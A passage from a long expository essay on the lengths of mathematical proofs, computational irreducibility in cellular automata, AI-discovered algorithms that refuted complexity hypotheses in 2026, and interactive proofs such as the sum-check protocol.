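2. If p does stop, the system can prove it, because a full record of the run amounts to a proof.
3. Compute B(n), list every possible text of up to B(n) symbols, and check whether any of them is a proof of "p stops".
4. If one is, then p stops, because the system is sound. If none is, then p never stops, because otherwise the list would have included a proof.
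5. This method would solve the halting problem for every program, which is impossible. So B can't exist.

Even if the bound B(n) on proof length were a tower of n twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on), some theorem would need a longer proof. *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers* (2020) derives the same result for pure predicate logic, which has no axioms about numbers.

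The length of a theorem's shortest proof has an upper limit that depends on the theorem's length, but nobody can compute this limit in general. Lacerda (2014), in *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver*, considers a program that searches through all proofs, shortest first, until it finds one of a given theorem. The program is only slightly longer than the theorem, so the proof it outputs can't be longer than the longest output of any halting program of that size. If a short theorem's shortest proof is very long, that proof is compressible because the search program is a short description of it, though running the program may take longer than anyone can wait.

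### Gödel's speed-up theorem

In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced that some theorems of arithmetic have much shorter proofs in a higher-order system. First-order arithmetic allows general statements about numbers, second-order arithmetic also allows them about sets of numbers, and each higher order adds sets of the objects introduced in the order before. For any computable function f, some theorem has a proof of k steps in one order but needs more than f(k) steps in the order below.

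Buss notes in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* that Gödel never gave a proof of his theorem on proof length. Mostowski (1952) and Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971) proved versions that count symbols. Gödel's version counts steps, which makes it harder to prove, because infinitely many proofs have k steps but only finitely many have k symbols. Buss published the first known proof of Gödel's version for arithmetic with addition and multiplication in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994).

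A self-referential sentence shows how the speed-up can happen. Let G be the sentence "Peano arithmetic has no proof of G shorter than a googolplex symbols", where Peano arithmetic is the standard first-order system and a googolplex is 10^(10^100). If a shorter proof existed, G would be false and Peano arithmetic would have proved a falsehood, so G is true. Peano arithmetic can also prove G by checking that no text shorter than a googolplex symbols is a proof of G, but this takes more than a googolplex symbols. The short argument assumes that Peano arithmetic is free of contradictions, which it can't prove about itself. Adding this assumption as an axiom makes a short proof of G possible.

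Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem covers almost any new axiom A that the old system T can't prove. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) contains a machine-checked version. The argument uses statements of the form "A or S", each of which has a proof of a few lines once A is an axiom. If the proofs in T were longer by at most a computable amount, a limited search would determine whether T proves "A or S". But T proves it exactly when S follows from T together with "not A", and for ordinary arithmetic no algorithm can decide that.

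This speed-up is rather easy to get, since "A or S" is trivial once we assume A. A theorem of Harvey Friedman's is better evidence that the effect matters outside logic. He proved that for some number n, any sequence of n rooted trees whose kth tree has at most k + 10 vertices contains a tree that fits inside a later one. This has a short proof in second-order arithmetic, but its shortest proof in Peano arithmetic is longer than an exponential tower of a thousand twos.

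### Boolos's curious inference

The logician George Boolos gave a compact example in "A Curious Inference" (1987). Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, set out its five axioms, which in ordinary number notation are:

- f(x, 1) = 2
- f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2
- f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y))
- 1 has the property D.
- If x has D, then x + 1 has D.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has property D. The axioms make f grow extremely fast: f(1, y) is 2y, f(2, y) is 2^y, and f(3, y) is an exponential tower of y twos. The value of f(4, 4) is already a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

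One can prove the conclusion by starting from 1 and applying the last axiom until reaching f(5, 5), but the universe has too few atoms to write this out. A first-order proof without lemmas can't be much shorter, because it can only apply the axioms to particular numbers, and it has to apply the last one to every number below f(5, 5). If it left out some number k, we could let D mean "is at most k". Everything the proof relied on would then be true, but its conclusion would be false.

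Second-order logic makes a short proof possible because it allows statements about all sets. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. An object is reachable if it belongs to every inductive set.

1. The things with property D form an inductive set, by the last two axioms. So everything reachable has D, and we only need to show that f(5, 5) is reachable.
2. Call x good if f(x, y) is reachable for every reachable y. Then 1 is good, because f(1, 1) is 2 and each increase in y adds 2.
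3. If x is good, so is x + 1. The value f(x + 1, 1) is 2, which is reachable. And if f(x + 1, y) is reachable, then so is f(x, f(x + 1, y)), because x is good. By the third axiom, this is f(x + 1, y + 1).
4. Using step 3 four times shows that 5 is good. Since 5 is reachable, f(5, 5) is too.

The formal version takes about a page. The proof never calculates f(5, 5), and one more use of step 3 would handle f(6, 6). It also explains the result much better than counting up to f(5, 5) could.

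The hard part is thinking of the right concepts. Benzmüller and colleagues report that no higher-order automatic theorem prover at the time could solve the problem as stated. When they supplied definitions corresponding to "inductive" and "f(x, y) is reachable", several provers found the lemmas by themselves. When the two definitions were merged into one, the prover E finished in a few milliseconds.

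### What lemmas save

A lemma is a statement proved once and then used as often as needed. Logicians call this use a cut. In the 1930s, Gerhard Gentzen showed how to remove every cut from a first-order proof, but the resulting proof can be enormously longer.

Suppose 0 has a property F, and x + 1 has F whenever x does. Without lemmas, proving that 2^1000 has F takes 2^1000 uses of the rule. Call x a safe jump if adding x to anything with F gives something with F. The number 1 is a safe jump, and if x is a safe jump then so is 2x, because we can jump by x twice. A thousand doublings show that 2^1000 is a safe jump, so 2^1000 has F because 0 does. Lemmas about safe jumps can prove in a similar way that a number like 2^(2^1000) has F, and each further layer of lemmas adds another exponential. So no tower of exponentials of fixed height limits how much longer a proof can get when its lemmas are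 removed.

*Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility* (2000) uses graphs to trace how each formula's influence spreads through a proof. It shows that short proofs about certain large numbers must have cycles in their graphs, and that removing these cycles lengthens the proofs by more than any fixed tower of exponentials.

Any first-order proof of Boolos's inference is too long to write out, even with lemmas. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) explains that the lemma one would want is about all properties, which first-order logic can't express. This rules out only one shortcut, but the general bound on cut elimination rules out the others. Removing the lemmas from a proof of N symbols produces a proof whose length is at most roughly a tower of N twos. For Boolos's inference, the lemma-free proof would need about f(5, 5) steps, a tower so tall that N itself would be too large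 to write out.

However, this limit applies only to proofs from Boolos's five axioms alone. ZFC is also a first-order system, but its axioms about sets let it express the short proof.

### The pigeonhole principle

By the pigeonhole principle, if n + 1 pigeons occupy n holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. For each n, a formula can express this using variables p_ij, each meaning "pigeon i is in hole j". The formula is a tautology, meaning it is true whichever of its variables are true.

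Resolution is a simple system for proving tautologies. A resolution proof assumes the formula is false and derives a contradiction. Every line is a list of alternatives, and the only rule combines "A or x" with "B or not x" to give "A or B". Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle grow exponentially with the number of holes, n. *Efficient adversaries* (Khaniki, Pich and Sokolov, 2026) gives a new proof that resolution needs at least about 2^(n^(1/4)) steps even with 2^(n^(1/5)) pigeons.

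Stephen Cook had already found a way around this in 1976. Take away the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, move it to the hole the last pigeon has just left. Now n pigeons occupy n − 1 holes, still without sharing. We can define a new variable for "pigeon i is in hole j after the move":

$$q_{ij} = p_{ij} \lor (p_{in} \land p_{n+1,j})$$

Repeating the move eventually leaves two pigeons and one hole, which is a contradiction. Resolution with such definitions has a polynomial-length proof.

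Whether a system has short proofs of the principle depends on what its lines can express, and in particular on whether they can count.

| System | What a line can be | Pigeonhole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | a list of alternatives | exponential |
| Bounded-depth Frege | a formula with a fixed limit on nesting | exponential |
| The same, with counting modulo a prime | as above, plus remainders | no lower bound known |
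| Frege | any propositional formula | polynomial |

Frege systems are the usual textbook systems of propositional logic. Krajíček (2026) says in *Pseudo-solutions of polynomial systems* that the case of counting modulo a prime has been open for over thirty years. He reduces it to a question about search trees, which he leaves open.

### NP versus coNP

A truth table proves any tautology, but with 100 variables it has 2^100 rows. NP equals coNP if and only if some proof system gives every tautology a short proof. NP contains the yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a computer can check quickly, and coNP contains those whose "no" answers do. An assignment that makes a formula false is a short certificate that the formula is not a tautology, but the natural certificate that a formula is a tautology is a proof, which may be long.

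In 1979 Cook and Robert Reckhow defined a proof system as any fast method of checking proofs in which all tautologies, and only tautologies, have proofs. They showed that NP equals coNP exactly when some such system has proofs of polynomial length for every tautology. If NP and coNP differ, every proof system, including resolution, ZFC and Lean, has short tautologies without short proofs. But the hard tautologies may differ between systems. It wouldn't follow that some tautology is hard in all of them, because we can always design a system that has that tautology as an axiom.

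Most experts expect NP and coNP to differ, but nobody had proved it by early December 2026. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes as open. Its author, Lance Fortnow, doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A reader replied that someone a few centuries ago could have said the same of the Kepler conjecture, whose proof also had to rule out infinitely many possibilities.

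AI has proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic, followed a few hours later by OpenAI, released machine-checked proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This means that no polynomial-size sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, a matrix function closely related to the determinant. But Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that these algebraic computations may be much weaker than ordinary ones, so the proofs offer no technique for P versus NP.

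Khaniki and colleagues say that the known lower bounds on proof length cover only very weak systems. No one has shown that any family of tautologies in ordinary propositional logic needs proofs of more than polynomial length in Frege systems. *Exponential Gaps Between Intuitionistic Linear Extended Frege Systems* (2026) notes that exponential bounds exist for Frege systems in some other logics, including intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every statement is either true or false.

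If P = NP, then NP = coNP and every tautology has a short proof. Proofs of statements about all numbers would not get shorter. According to Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), P = NP would let us find a theorem's proof efficiently only if that proof was not too long.

### How far a richer system can help

These results show that proof length depends on the axioms and concepts a system allows, so a claim that a truth has no short explanation is always relative to a given language. Lean allows lemmas, new definitions and statements about all properties, so the lower bounds for resolution and cut-free proofs don't apply to it. A long Lean proof might become much shorter once someone finds a better concept.

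Strengthening the system doesn't always make proofs much shorter. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* describes a comparison by Caldon and Ignjatović that starts from a very weak arithmetic limited to finite methods. Allowing a modest form of induction over statements about infinitely many numbers shortens some proofs more than exponentially. Richer theories that also include sets of numbers don't shorten proofs significantly further. De Rezende's *Some Open Problems in Proof Complexity* lists as an open question whether any proof system for tautologies is optimal, meaning that its proofs are never much longer than those of any other system.

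No single system for arithmetic can keep all proofs within a computable limit. The argument against B used only statements of the form "p stops", and basic arithmetic can prove every true one. If a stronger sound system had proofs of all the true ones within a computable limit, we could solve the halting problem by searching its proofs. So whatever axioms and concepts we add, some short theorems of basic arithmetic will still have only extremely long proofs in the new system. A further system can shorten the proof of any one of these theorems, if only by taking the theorem as an axiom, but a proof that just cites the axiom explains nothing.

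## Computational irreducibility: processes that may have no shortcut

If a planet and its star were alone in space, an astronomer could use a formula to calculate the planet's position in a thousand years without working through the days in between. For some other processes, the only known way to find step 1,000,000 is to carry out the 999,999 steps before it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called such processes computationally irreducible in 1985, and conjectured that most processes have no shortcut. An irreducible process can't have an explanation that lets a reader work out the result quickly, because that explanation would be a shortcut.

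### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Wolfram's standard examples are the elementary cellular automata, in which each cell has one of two colours and its next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule specifies the middle cell's next colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Each rule is numbered by reading its eight outputs as a binary number.

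Rule 90 makes a cell black if exactly one of its neighbours was black. Rule 30 depends on the left neighbour. If that was white, the cell turns black when either the cell itself or its right neighbour was black. If the left neighbour was black, the cell turns black only when both of the others were white. Starting from one black cell, and writing 1 for black, the first rows are:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
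|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |
| 5 | 10100000101 | 11011110111 |

Rule 90 produces Pascal's triangle, with black cells for the odd numbers. Each number in the triangle is the sum of the two above it, and a sum is odd when exactly one of the two is odd. This gives a formula for the pattern, where entry k of row n, counting from 0, is black exactly when n has a 1 in every binary place where k has a 1. One million is 11110100001001000000 in binary, with seven 1s, so row one million has 2⁷ = 128 black cells among its 2,000,001. A person can use the formula to find the positions of those 128 cells by hand, whereas running the rule that far takes about a trillion cell updates.

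Nobody knows a formula like this for Rule 30. Its centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and passes the standard tests of randomness, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*. Wolfram's software Mathematica used the rule for years to generate random integers. Like the digits of π, the column has a very short description that offers no quick way to compute a distant entry.

### Wolfram's argument

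Wolfram's case rests on his Principle of Computational Equivalence. A system computes its own future by following its rules, and anyone who wants to predict it must also compute. The principle holds that the predictor's computation can be at most as sophisticated as the system's, so the predictor can't systematically jump ahead. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram argues that an AI faces the same limit because it is also a computation, so the answer to whether AI can solve all of science is "inevitably and firmly no".

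Science is still possible, in Wolfram's view, because every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", meaning aspects that one can predict with limited effort. Rule 30 has some. Its left side settles into regular stripes. In the 1980s the mathematician Erica Jen also proved that no two neighbouring columns can both end up repeating, and the proof needs no long run of the rule:

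1. The rule works backwards from right to left. A cell's old colour, its new colour and its right neighbour's old colour together fix its left neighbour's old colour.
2. So if two neighbouring columns repeat with period p from some step on, the column to their left does too, and so does every column further left.
3. But a column far to the left stays white for a very long time before the pattern reaches it. If it is white for a full period after the repetition has set in, it must stay white forever.
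4. The left edge of the pattern is always black, so the column does turn black when the edge arrives. This is a contradiction.

Wolfram expects AI to help find pockets like these but not to escape the limit. In one test, he trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a 64-cell-wide cellular automaton, then had it continue patterns it hadn't seen. It was mostly right where the behaviour was simple and only vaguely right elsewhere. More training helped, though less and less. The test covered only a small network that learns from examples, but an AI can also look for a shortcut the way a mathematician does, by finding an algorithm and proving that it works.

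The principle of computational equivalence doesn't show that a process has no shortcut, because two systems may be able to compute the same things even though one is far faster. For example, repeated addition and long multiplication give the same products, but only long multiplication is practical for 20-digit numbers.

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram names Gödel's theorem as the earlier limit closest to irreducibility, and the essay on AI calls irreducibility "a sharpening" of the theorem. Unlike Gödel's theorem, the claim that most complex systems are irreducible is still a conjecture.

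Wolfram raises the possibility that the mathematics and science people choose to study lies entirely within pockets of reducibility. He replies that mathematics is hard because people keep running into irreducibility. But it could equally be hard because shortcuts exist and are difficult to find.

### Making "no shortcut" exact

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, show that the obvious definition of irreducibility, that no program can reach state n without passing through every earlier state, is too strict. A program could compute every row of Rule 30 with black and white swapped, then swap them back at the end. It would never produce any of the true earlier rows, so Rule 30 would count as reducible under this definition, even though the program saved no work. An exact definition has to count this program as following the same path.

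Their solution allows a program to *approximate* the step-by-step computation. A program does this if, on its way to state n, it writes down data r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, in order, and one fixed procedure can turn each rᵢ into the true state i with far less computation than a step takes on average. A process is irreducible if every program that computes its nth state, for all n, is such an approximation.

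No program for an irreducible process can therefore run faster than the best step-by-step simulation by more than a constant factor. Any such program leaves a trail, and converting each item of the trail as it appears turns the program into a full simulation that takes negligibly more time and can't be faster than the best one. The definition ignores constant factors because packing several symbols into a single cell can nearly always speed up a Turing machine by a constant factor.

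Computational irreducibility is also defined only for infinite sequences of results, because the fastest program for any single result simply prints the answer. The claim that computing the digits of π is irreducible therefore has an exact meaning only if it refers to computing the nth digit for every n, not to a single digit such as the millionth.

Zwirn and Delahaye had no proof that any specific process meets the definition. They listed candidates, including 2ⁿ in decimal, n factorial, the nth prime, Rule 30 and Rule 110, but some of these already had shortcuts. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) points out that squaring 3ⁿ gives 3²ⁿ directly, skipping the powers in between, and the same method works for 2ⁿ. The factors of n factorial can be multiplied in any order, which also allows much faster methods. Methods that go back to the nineteenth century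 count the primes below a given number without listing them, and this leads to the nth prime far sooner than going through all the earlier ones.

Zwirn suggests a better candidate, built from one binary digit of each power of 3 up to the nth, but that has no proof either. He also cites Reisinger and colleagues, who rewrote a game with easily predictable rules in an equivalent form that looked irreducible, so whether a process looks irreducible can depend on how one writes it down.

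### What mathematicians have proved

The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some problems have no large speed-up. Its proof resembles that of the halting problem.

1. Take this problem: given a program p whose text has n symbols, run p on its own text for n² steps. If it answers yes in that time, answer no. Otherwise, answer yes.
2. The direct method is to run p and watch. This takes slightly more than n² steps, because of the overhead of running one program inside another.
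3. Suppose some program D always solved the problem in fewer than n² steps, and give D its own text. It finishes in time, so the right answer is the opposite of whatever D answers. So D is wrong about itself, and can't exist.

The same holds for n³, 2ⁿ and other ordinary limits. Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that no general-purpose accelerator can speed up a universal machine, one that runs any program it is given, by more than a small logarithmic factor across all programs. But the problem in step 1 was built to defeat shortcuts, and the theorem does not show whether any particular process that people want to predict has one.

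Rule 110 is a more natural case. In a paper published in 2004, Matthew Cook proved that it is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. His original construction could be exponentially slower than the machine it imitated. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found one that is only polynomially slower, and concluded that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. A very fast parallel method for predicting it would therefore give one for every problem solvable in polynomial time. Most experts think this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

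Their construction, combined with the time hierarchy theorem, also proves that Rule 110 has no formula like Rule 90's that works for every starting row. Rule 90's formula makes the work grow with the number of digits in n, not with n itself. A formula like that for Rule 110 would let us finish exponentially long computations in polynomial time, which the theorem forbids. The proof doesn't rule out smaller savings, such as a method that takes n steps where the simulation takes n². It also doesn't settle whether such a formula exists for particular starting rows, including a single black cell.

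Nothing of this kind is known for Rule 30. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered prizes for answers to three questions about the centre column, worth $10,000 each according to Silicon UK. The questions are whether the column never becomes periodic, whether black and white appear equally often in the long run, and whether computing its nth cell takes at least on the order of n steps. The first billion cells show no period, and as of October 2026 Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler still described the first question as unproved. Even a yes to the third question would fall well short of showing irreducibility, because running the rule to step n takes about n² cell updates, and a method that needed only n steps would be a large shortcut.

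Another possibility, besides irreducibility and an ordinary fast formula, is that a problem has no best program. A theorem of Manuel Blum's, which Zwirn also mentions, shows that for some artificial problems, every program that solves the problem has an alternative that is far faster.

### Logical depth

In 1988, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth as a measure of how much work has gone into a single object. A string's logical depth is the running time of the shortest program that produces it. A more careful version uses the fastest program that is nearly as short, because a program a few bits longer than the shortest may run far faster.

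A deep string has a short program that takes a very long time to run, and no program of about the same length is quick. A million zeros are shallow, and so are a million coin flips, since the shortest program for the flips just contains them and prints them. Zwirn and Delahaye give an extreme example of a deep string. List a million programs in a fixed order, and write 1 for each program that halts and 0 for each that doesn't. About 20 bits plus a fixed program are enough to describe this string, because we only need to know how many of the million halt. As with the first bits of Ω, we can then run all the programs until that many have stopped, but the time this takes grows faster than any computable function of the list's length.

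Unlike a random object, a deep object has a short account of its origin, but that account is a program that takes very long to run, so it is nearly useless to anyone who can't wait for the result. Under Bennett's "slow growth law", a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow string into a deep one. A string encrypted with a secret key is neither random nor deep, because it has a short program that runs quickly but is hard to find.

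Zwirn and Delahaye considered defining irreducibility through depth but decided against it. A yes-or-no answer is never deep, because "print yes" takes no time, but a sequence of such answers might be irreducible. This also limits the use of depth for explanation. A theorem's truth value is one bit, and people want to know how that value follows from what they already accept.

### Predicting part of the answer

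People seldom need to know the state of every cell. In 2004 Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for coarse descriptions of the elementary automata. They grouped the cells into blocks of two, three or four, gave each block a single colour, and searched for a simple rule that the blocks would follow exactly. They found one for 240 of the 256 automata, including some whose patterns look thoroughly irregular.

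Rule 146 produces an irregular pattern from most starting rows, but a coarser description of it is predictable. The rule makes a cell black if the cell and both its neighbours were black, or if the cell was white and exactly one neighbour was black. The coarser description groups cells into blocks of three, counts a block as black only if all three cells are black, and records every third step. Under Rule 146, three neighbouring cells are all black only if the five cells around the same spot were all black one step earlier, and therefore only if the nine cells around it were all black three steps earlier. So a block is black exactly when that block and both its neighbours were black at the previous recorded step, which is Rule 128. Solid black stretches lose one block at each end per recorded step until they vanish, and one can calculate when without running Rule 146.

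But this description gives only the positions of the solid black stretches and omits the irregular pattern between them. Whether that counts as predicting the system depends on what one wants to know. Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse description for 16 rules, including Rule 30, although a search using larger blocks might find one.

Shortcuts can also be exact. Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a square grid, and like Rule 110 it is universal. In the 1980s Bill Gosper devised Hashlife, an algorithm that stores what each square region turned into after a number of steps and reuses the result whenever the same region appears again. It builds large squares from smaller ones and large jumps in time from smaller jumps. For patterns with a lot of repetition it can go billions of steps ahead in seconds, but for disordered ones it gains little. Many interesting starting patterns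 are therefore easy to predict, even though universality guarantees that some are hard.

### The shortcuts that AI found in 2026

Computer scientists have much better evidence for some other barriers than for Rule 30. The best known concerns 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, each of the form "at least one of these three is true", where each of the three is a variable or its negation. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the n variables meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment means checking 2ⁿ of them. Better algorithms existed, but their running times all still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which is that for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

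Hundreds of results relied on ETH or its stronger version, SETH. Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) said that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions such as SETH, but that a disproof was unlikely in the near future.

Both fell in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input and 14 million tokens of output. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October, a day before Anthropic's paper appeared. Both results have Lean proofs. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time as roughly

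$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent still grows, but more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments. Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's version of the algorithm works. It turns the counting problem into a sum over a network in which every pair of nodes is linked. Each link carries some bits, and each node has a table with a number for every setting of the bits on its links. The task is to multiply the nodes' numbers for each setting of all the bits and add up the products. The algorithm rewrites the condition that both ends of a link agree as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which takes less computation. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the rewriting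 on the smaller network.

Each extra level squares the number of nodes and divides the exponent per bit by √2. L levels therefore give 2^(2^L) nodes and a saving of 2^(L/2), which produces the square root in the running time. This trade-off also makes the algorithm useless in practice. To beat the best known methods on general 3-SAT, the exponent per bit has to fall to about a ten-thousandth. That takes about 27 levels and so 2^(2^27) nodes, a number with 40 million digits.

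Majdoddin calculates that Anthropic's algorithm, as published, starts to win at about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables, and reduces this to an estimated 2^(8.6 × 10⁹). He also proves that no algorithm in a class that includes this one can win below about 2^6000. OpenAI's algorithm is no more practical. Szeider shows in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. Computational Complexity predicts that it will never beat the programs people actually use for such formulas.

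So a defender of irreducibility can correctly say that the barrier still holds for every formula anyone will ever write down. But this is a different claim from the one that was disproved, and it rests on the same kind of evidence, namely that nobody has found anything better.

The refutation also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT takes too many variables. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show that many results based on ETH survive, with slightly weaker bounds, under an older hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. This hypothesis allows an exponent a little less than n, as in the new algorithms, but not as small as n^0.99 or n to any other power below 1. It is also unproven, and Brunner and colleagues discuss which weaker hypotheses could replace it if it is refuted.

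Two more barriers had fallen earlier that month. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had sped these up only by factors smaller than any power of n. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm discovered by Claude that lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Even for a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is less than 1.02, so the 3SUM improvement would save under 2 per cent if all else were equal. The improvements matter because the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses were that the exponents could not be lowered at all.

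The algorithm modifies a matrix multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, using an identity of Arnold Schönhage's from 1981, so that it does only the work needed for the desired entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same approach with other identities and failed. Lower bounds existed for both problems, but only for restricted kinds of algorithm that don't include the new one.

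The many failed attempts were also weaker evidence than they had seemed. Researchers had shown that dozens of problems were as hard as 3SUM or APSP, so years without progress on each of them appeared to support the hypotheses. But because of the same translations between problems, one new idea applied to many of them at once.

These shortcuts turned out to be explainable. By mid-November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) had presented a different fast algorithm for 3SUM that uses little more than subtraction and fits in about five pages.

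A list of fallen barriers is a biased sample, since nobody announces the ones that held. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models solved under 10 per cent of the problems they attempted for the October release. That release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that certain shortcuts to approximate answers don't exist unless P = NP. The 2016 post had named both that conjecture and SETH as assumptions nobody was likely to disprove soon, but only SETH turned out to be false. Rule 30 has had far less attention than 3-SAT, so forty years without a formula for it is weaker evidence that none exists.

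## Interactive and spot-checked proofs: conviction without understanding

People can become almost certain of a computation's result without running it, even if the computation has no shortcut. One way is an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and then decides whether to believe the prover's claim. The verifier doesn't trust the prover and chooses some of the questions at random. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives two requirements:

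- **Completeness.** If the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with a probability of at least 2/3.
- **Soundness.** If the claim is false, no prover, however powerful, convinces the verifier with a probability above 1/3.

Repeating the process brings both error rates as close to zero as one likes. Before Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the mid-1980s, a proof was a text that anyone could read alone.

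### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Showing the relabelling proves that they are isomorphic. Proving that no relabelling works is harder, since even 20 points have more than two quintillion relabellings, although good programs rarely have to try them all. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson found an interactive proof:

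1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs, relabels its points at random and shows the prover the result.
2. The prover names the graph it came from.
3. They do this k times, and the verifier accepts only if the prover is right every time.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one was relabelled. If they are isomorphic, the relabelled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess, and a cheating prover passes k rounds with probability 1 in 2^k. For 20 rounds, that is less than one in a million.

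The protocol works like a blind tasting. Someone who can tell two wines apart every time has shown that they taste different without describing either one. Similarly, the prover only has to give answers the verifier already knows, and never has to say how the graphs differ, even if the difference is as simple as a triangle that only one of them contains.

### The sum-check protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to check sums that have far too many terms to add up. One use is counting the assignments of true and false that satisfy a logical formula. Wu, in *The sum-check protocol*, explains how to turn the formula into a polynomial. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace "not A" with 1 − A, "A and B" with AB, and "A or B" with 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B). The formula "x or y" becomes

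$$f(x, y) = x + y - xy$$

This equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so its values for the four possible assignments add up to 3, the number of assignments that satisfy the formula.

The protocol uses arithmetic modulo a prime, meaning that only remainders count. With the prime 7, for example, 13 is the same as 6. An honest prover claims that the sum is 3, and the check goes as follows:

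1. The prover adds up the terms for y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x open, and sends g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = x + 1.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 2 = 3, then picks a random value for x, say 5. Since g(5) = 6, the prover now has to show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 6.
3. The prover sends h(y) = f(5, y) = 5 − 4y, which is the same as 5 + 3y.
4. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 5 + 8 = 13, which is 6, then picks a random value for y, say 2. This gives h(2) = 11, which is 4.
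5. The verifier calculates f(5, 2) = 5 + 2 − 10 = −3, which is also 4, and accepts.

Now suppose a dishonest prover claims that the sum is 4. Sending the true g(x) would expose the lie, so the prover sends a false polynomial such as 2x + 1, which passes the check because 1 + 3 = 4. Two different straight lines meet at most once, and this one agrees with the true g(x) = x + 1 only at x = 0. At x = 5 it gives 4, while the true value is 6. The prover must now defend this second false claim and might send 2y + 1, which again passes the check. At y = 2 this gives 5, but the verifier calculates f(5, 2) = 4 and rejects the claim.

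This cheat would have worked if the verifier had picked x = 0 or y = 3, which has a probability of 13 in 49. In general, for a polynomial with m variables and degree at most d in each, a cheat succeeds with a probability of at most md divided by the prime. With a 128-bit prime in this example, that is below 1 in 10^37.

With 100 variables, the sum has 2^100 terms, but the verifier needs only 100 short rounds and a single value of f. The prover still has to compute the whole sum.

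The same method can prove that no assignment satisfies a formula, by showing that the count is zero. Unless NP = coNP, no proof system has short written proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas. A short conversation can replace the long proof because the verifier asks random questions and accepts a tiny risk of error.

### IP = PSPACE

*Lecture Notes 22* dates Lund and colleagues' result to 13 December 1989 and Adi Shamir's stronger theorem, IP = PSPACE, to 26 December. IP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out who wins a game like Go with a turn limit if both sides play perfectly.

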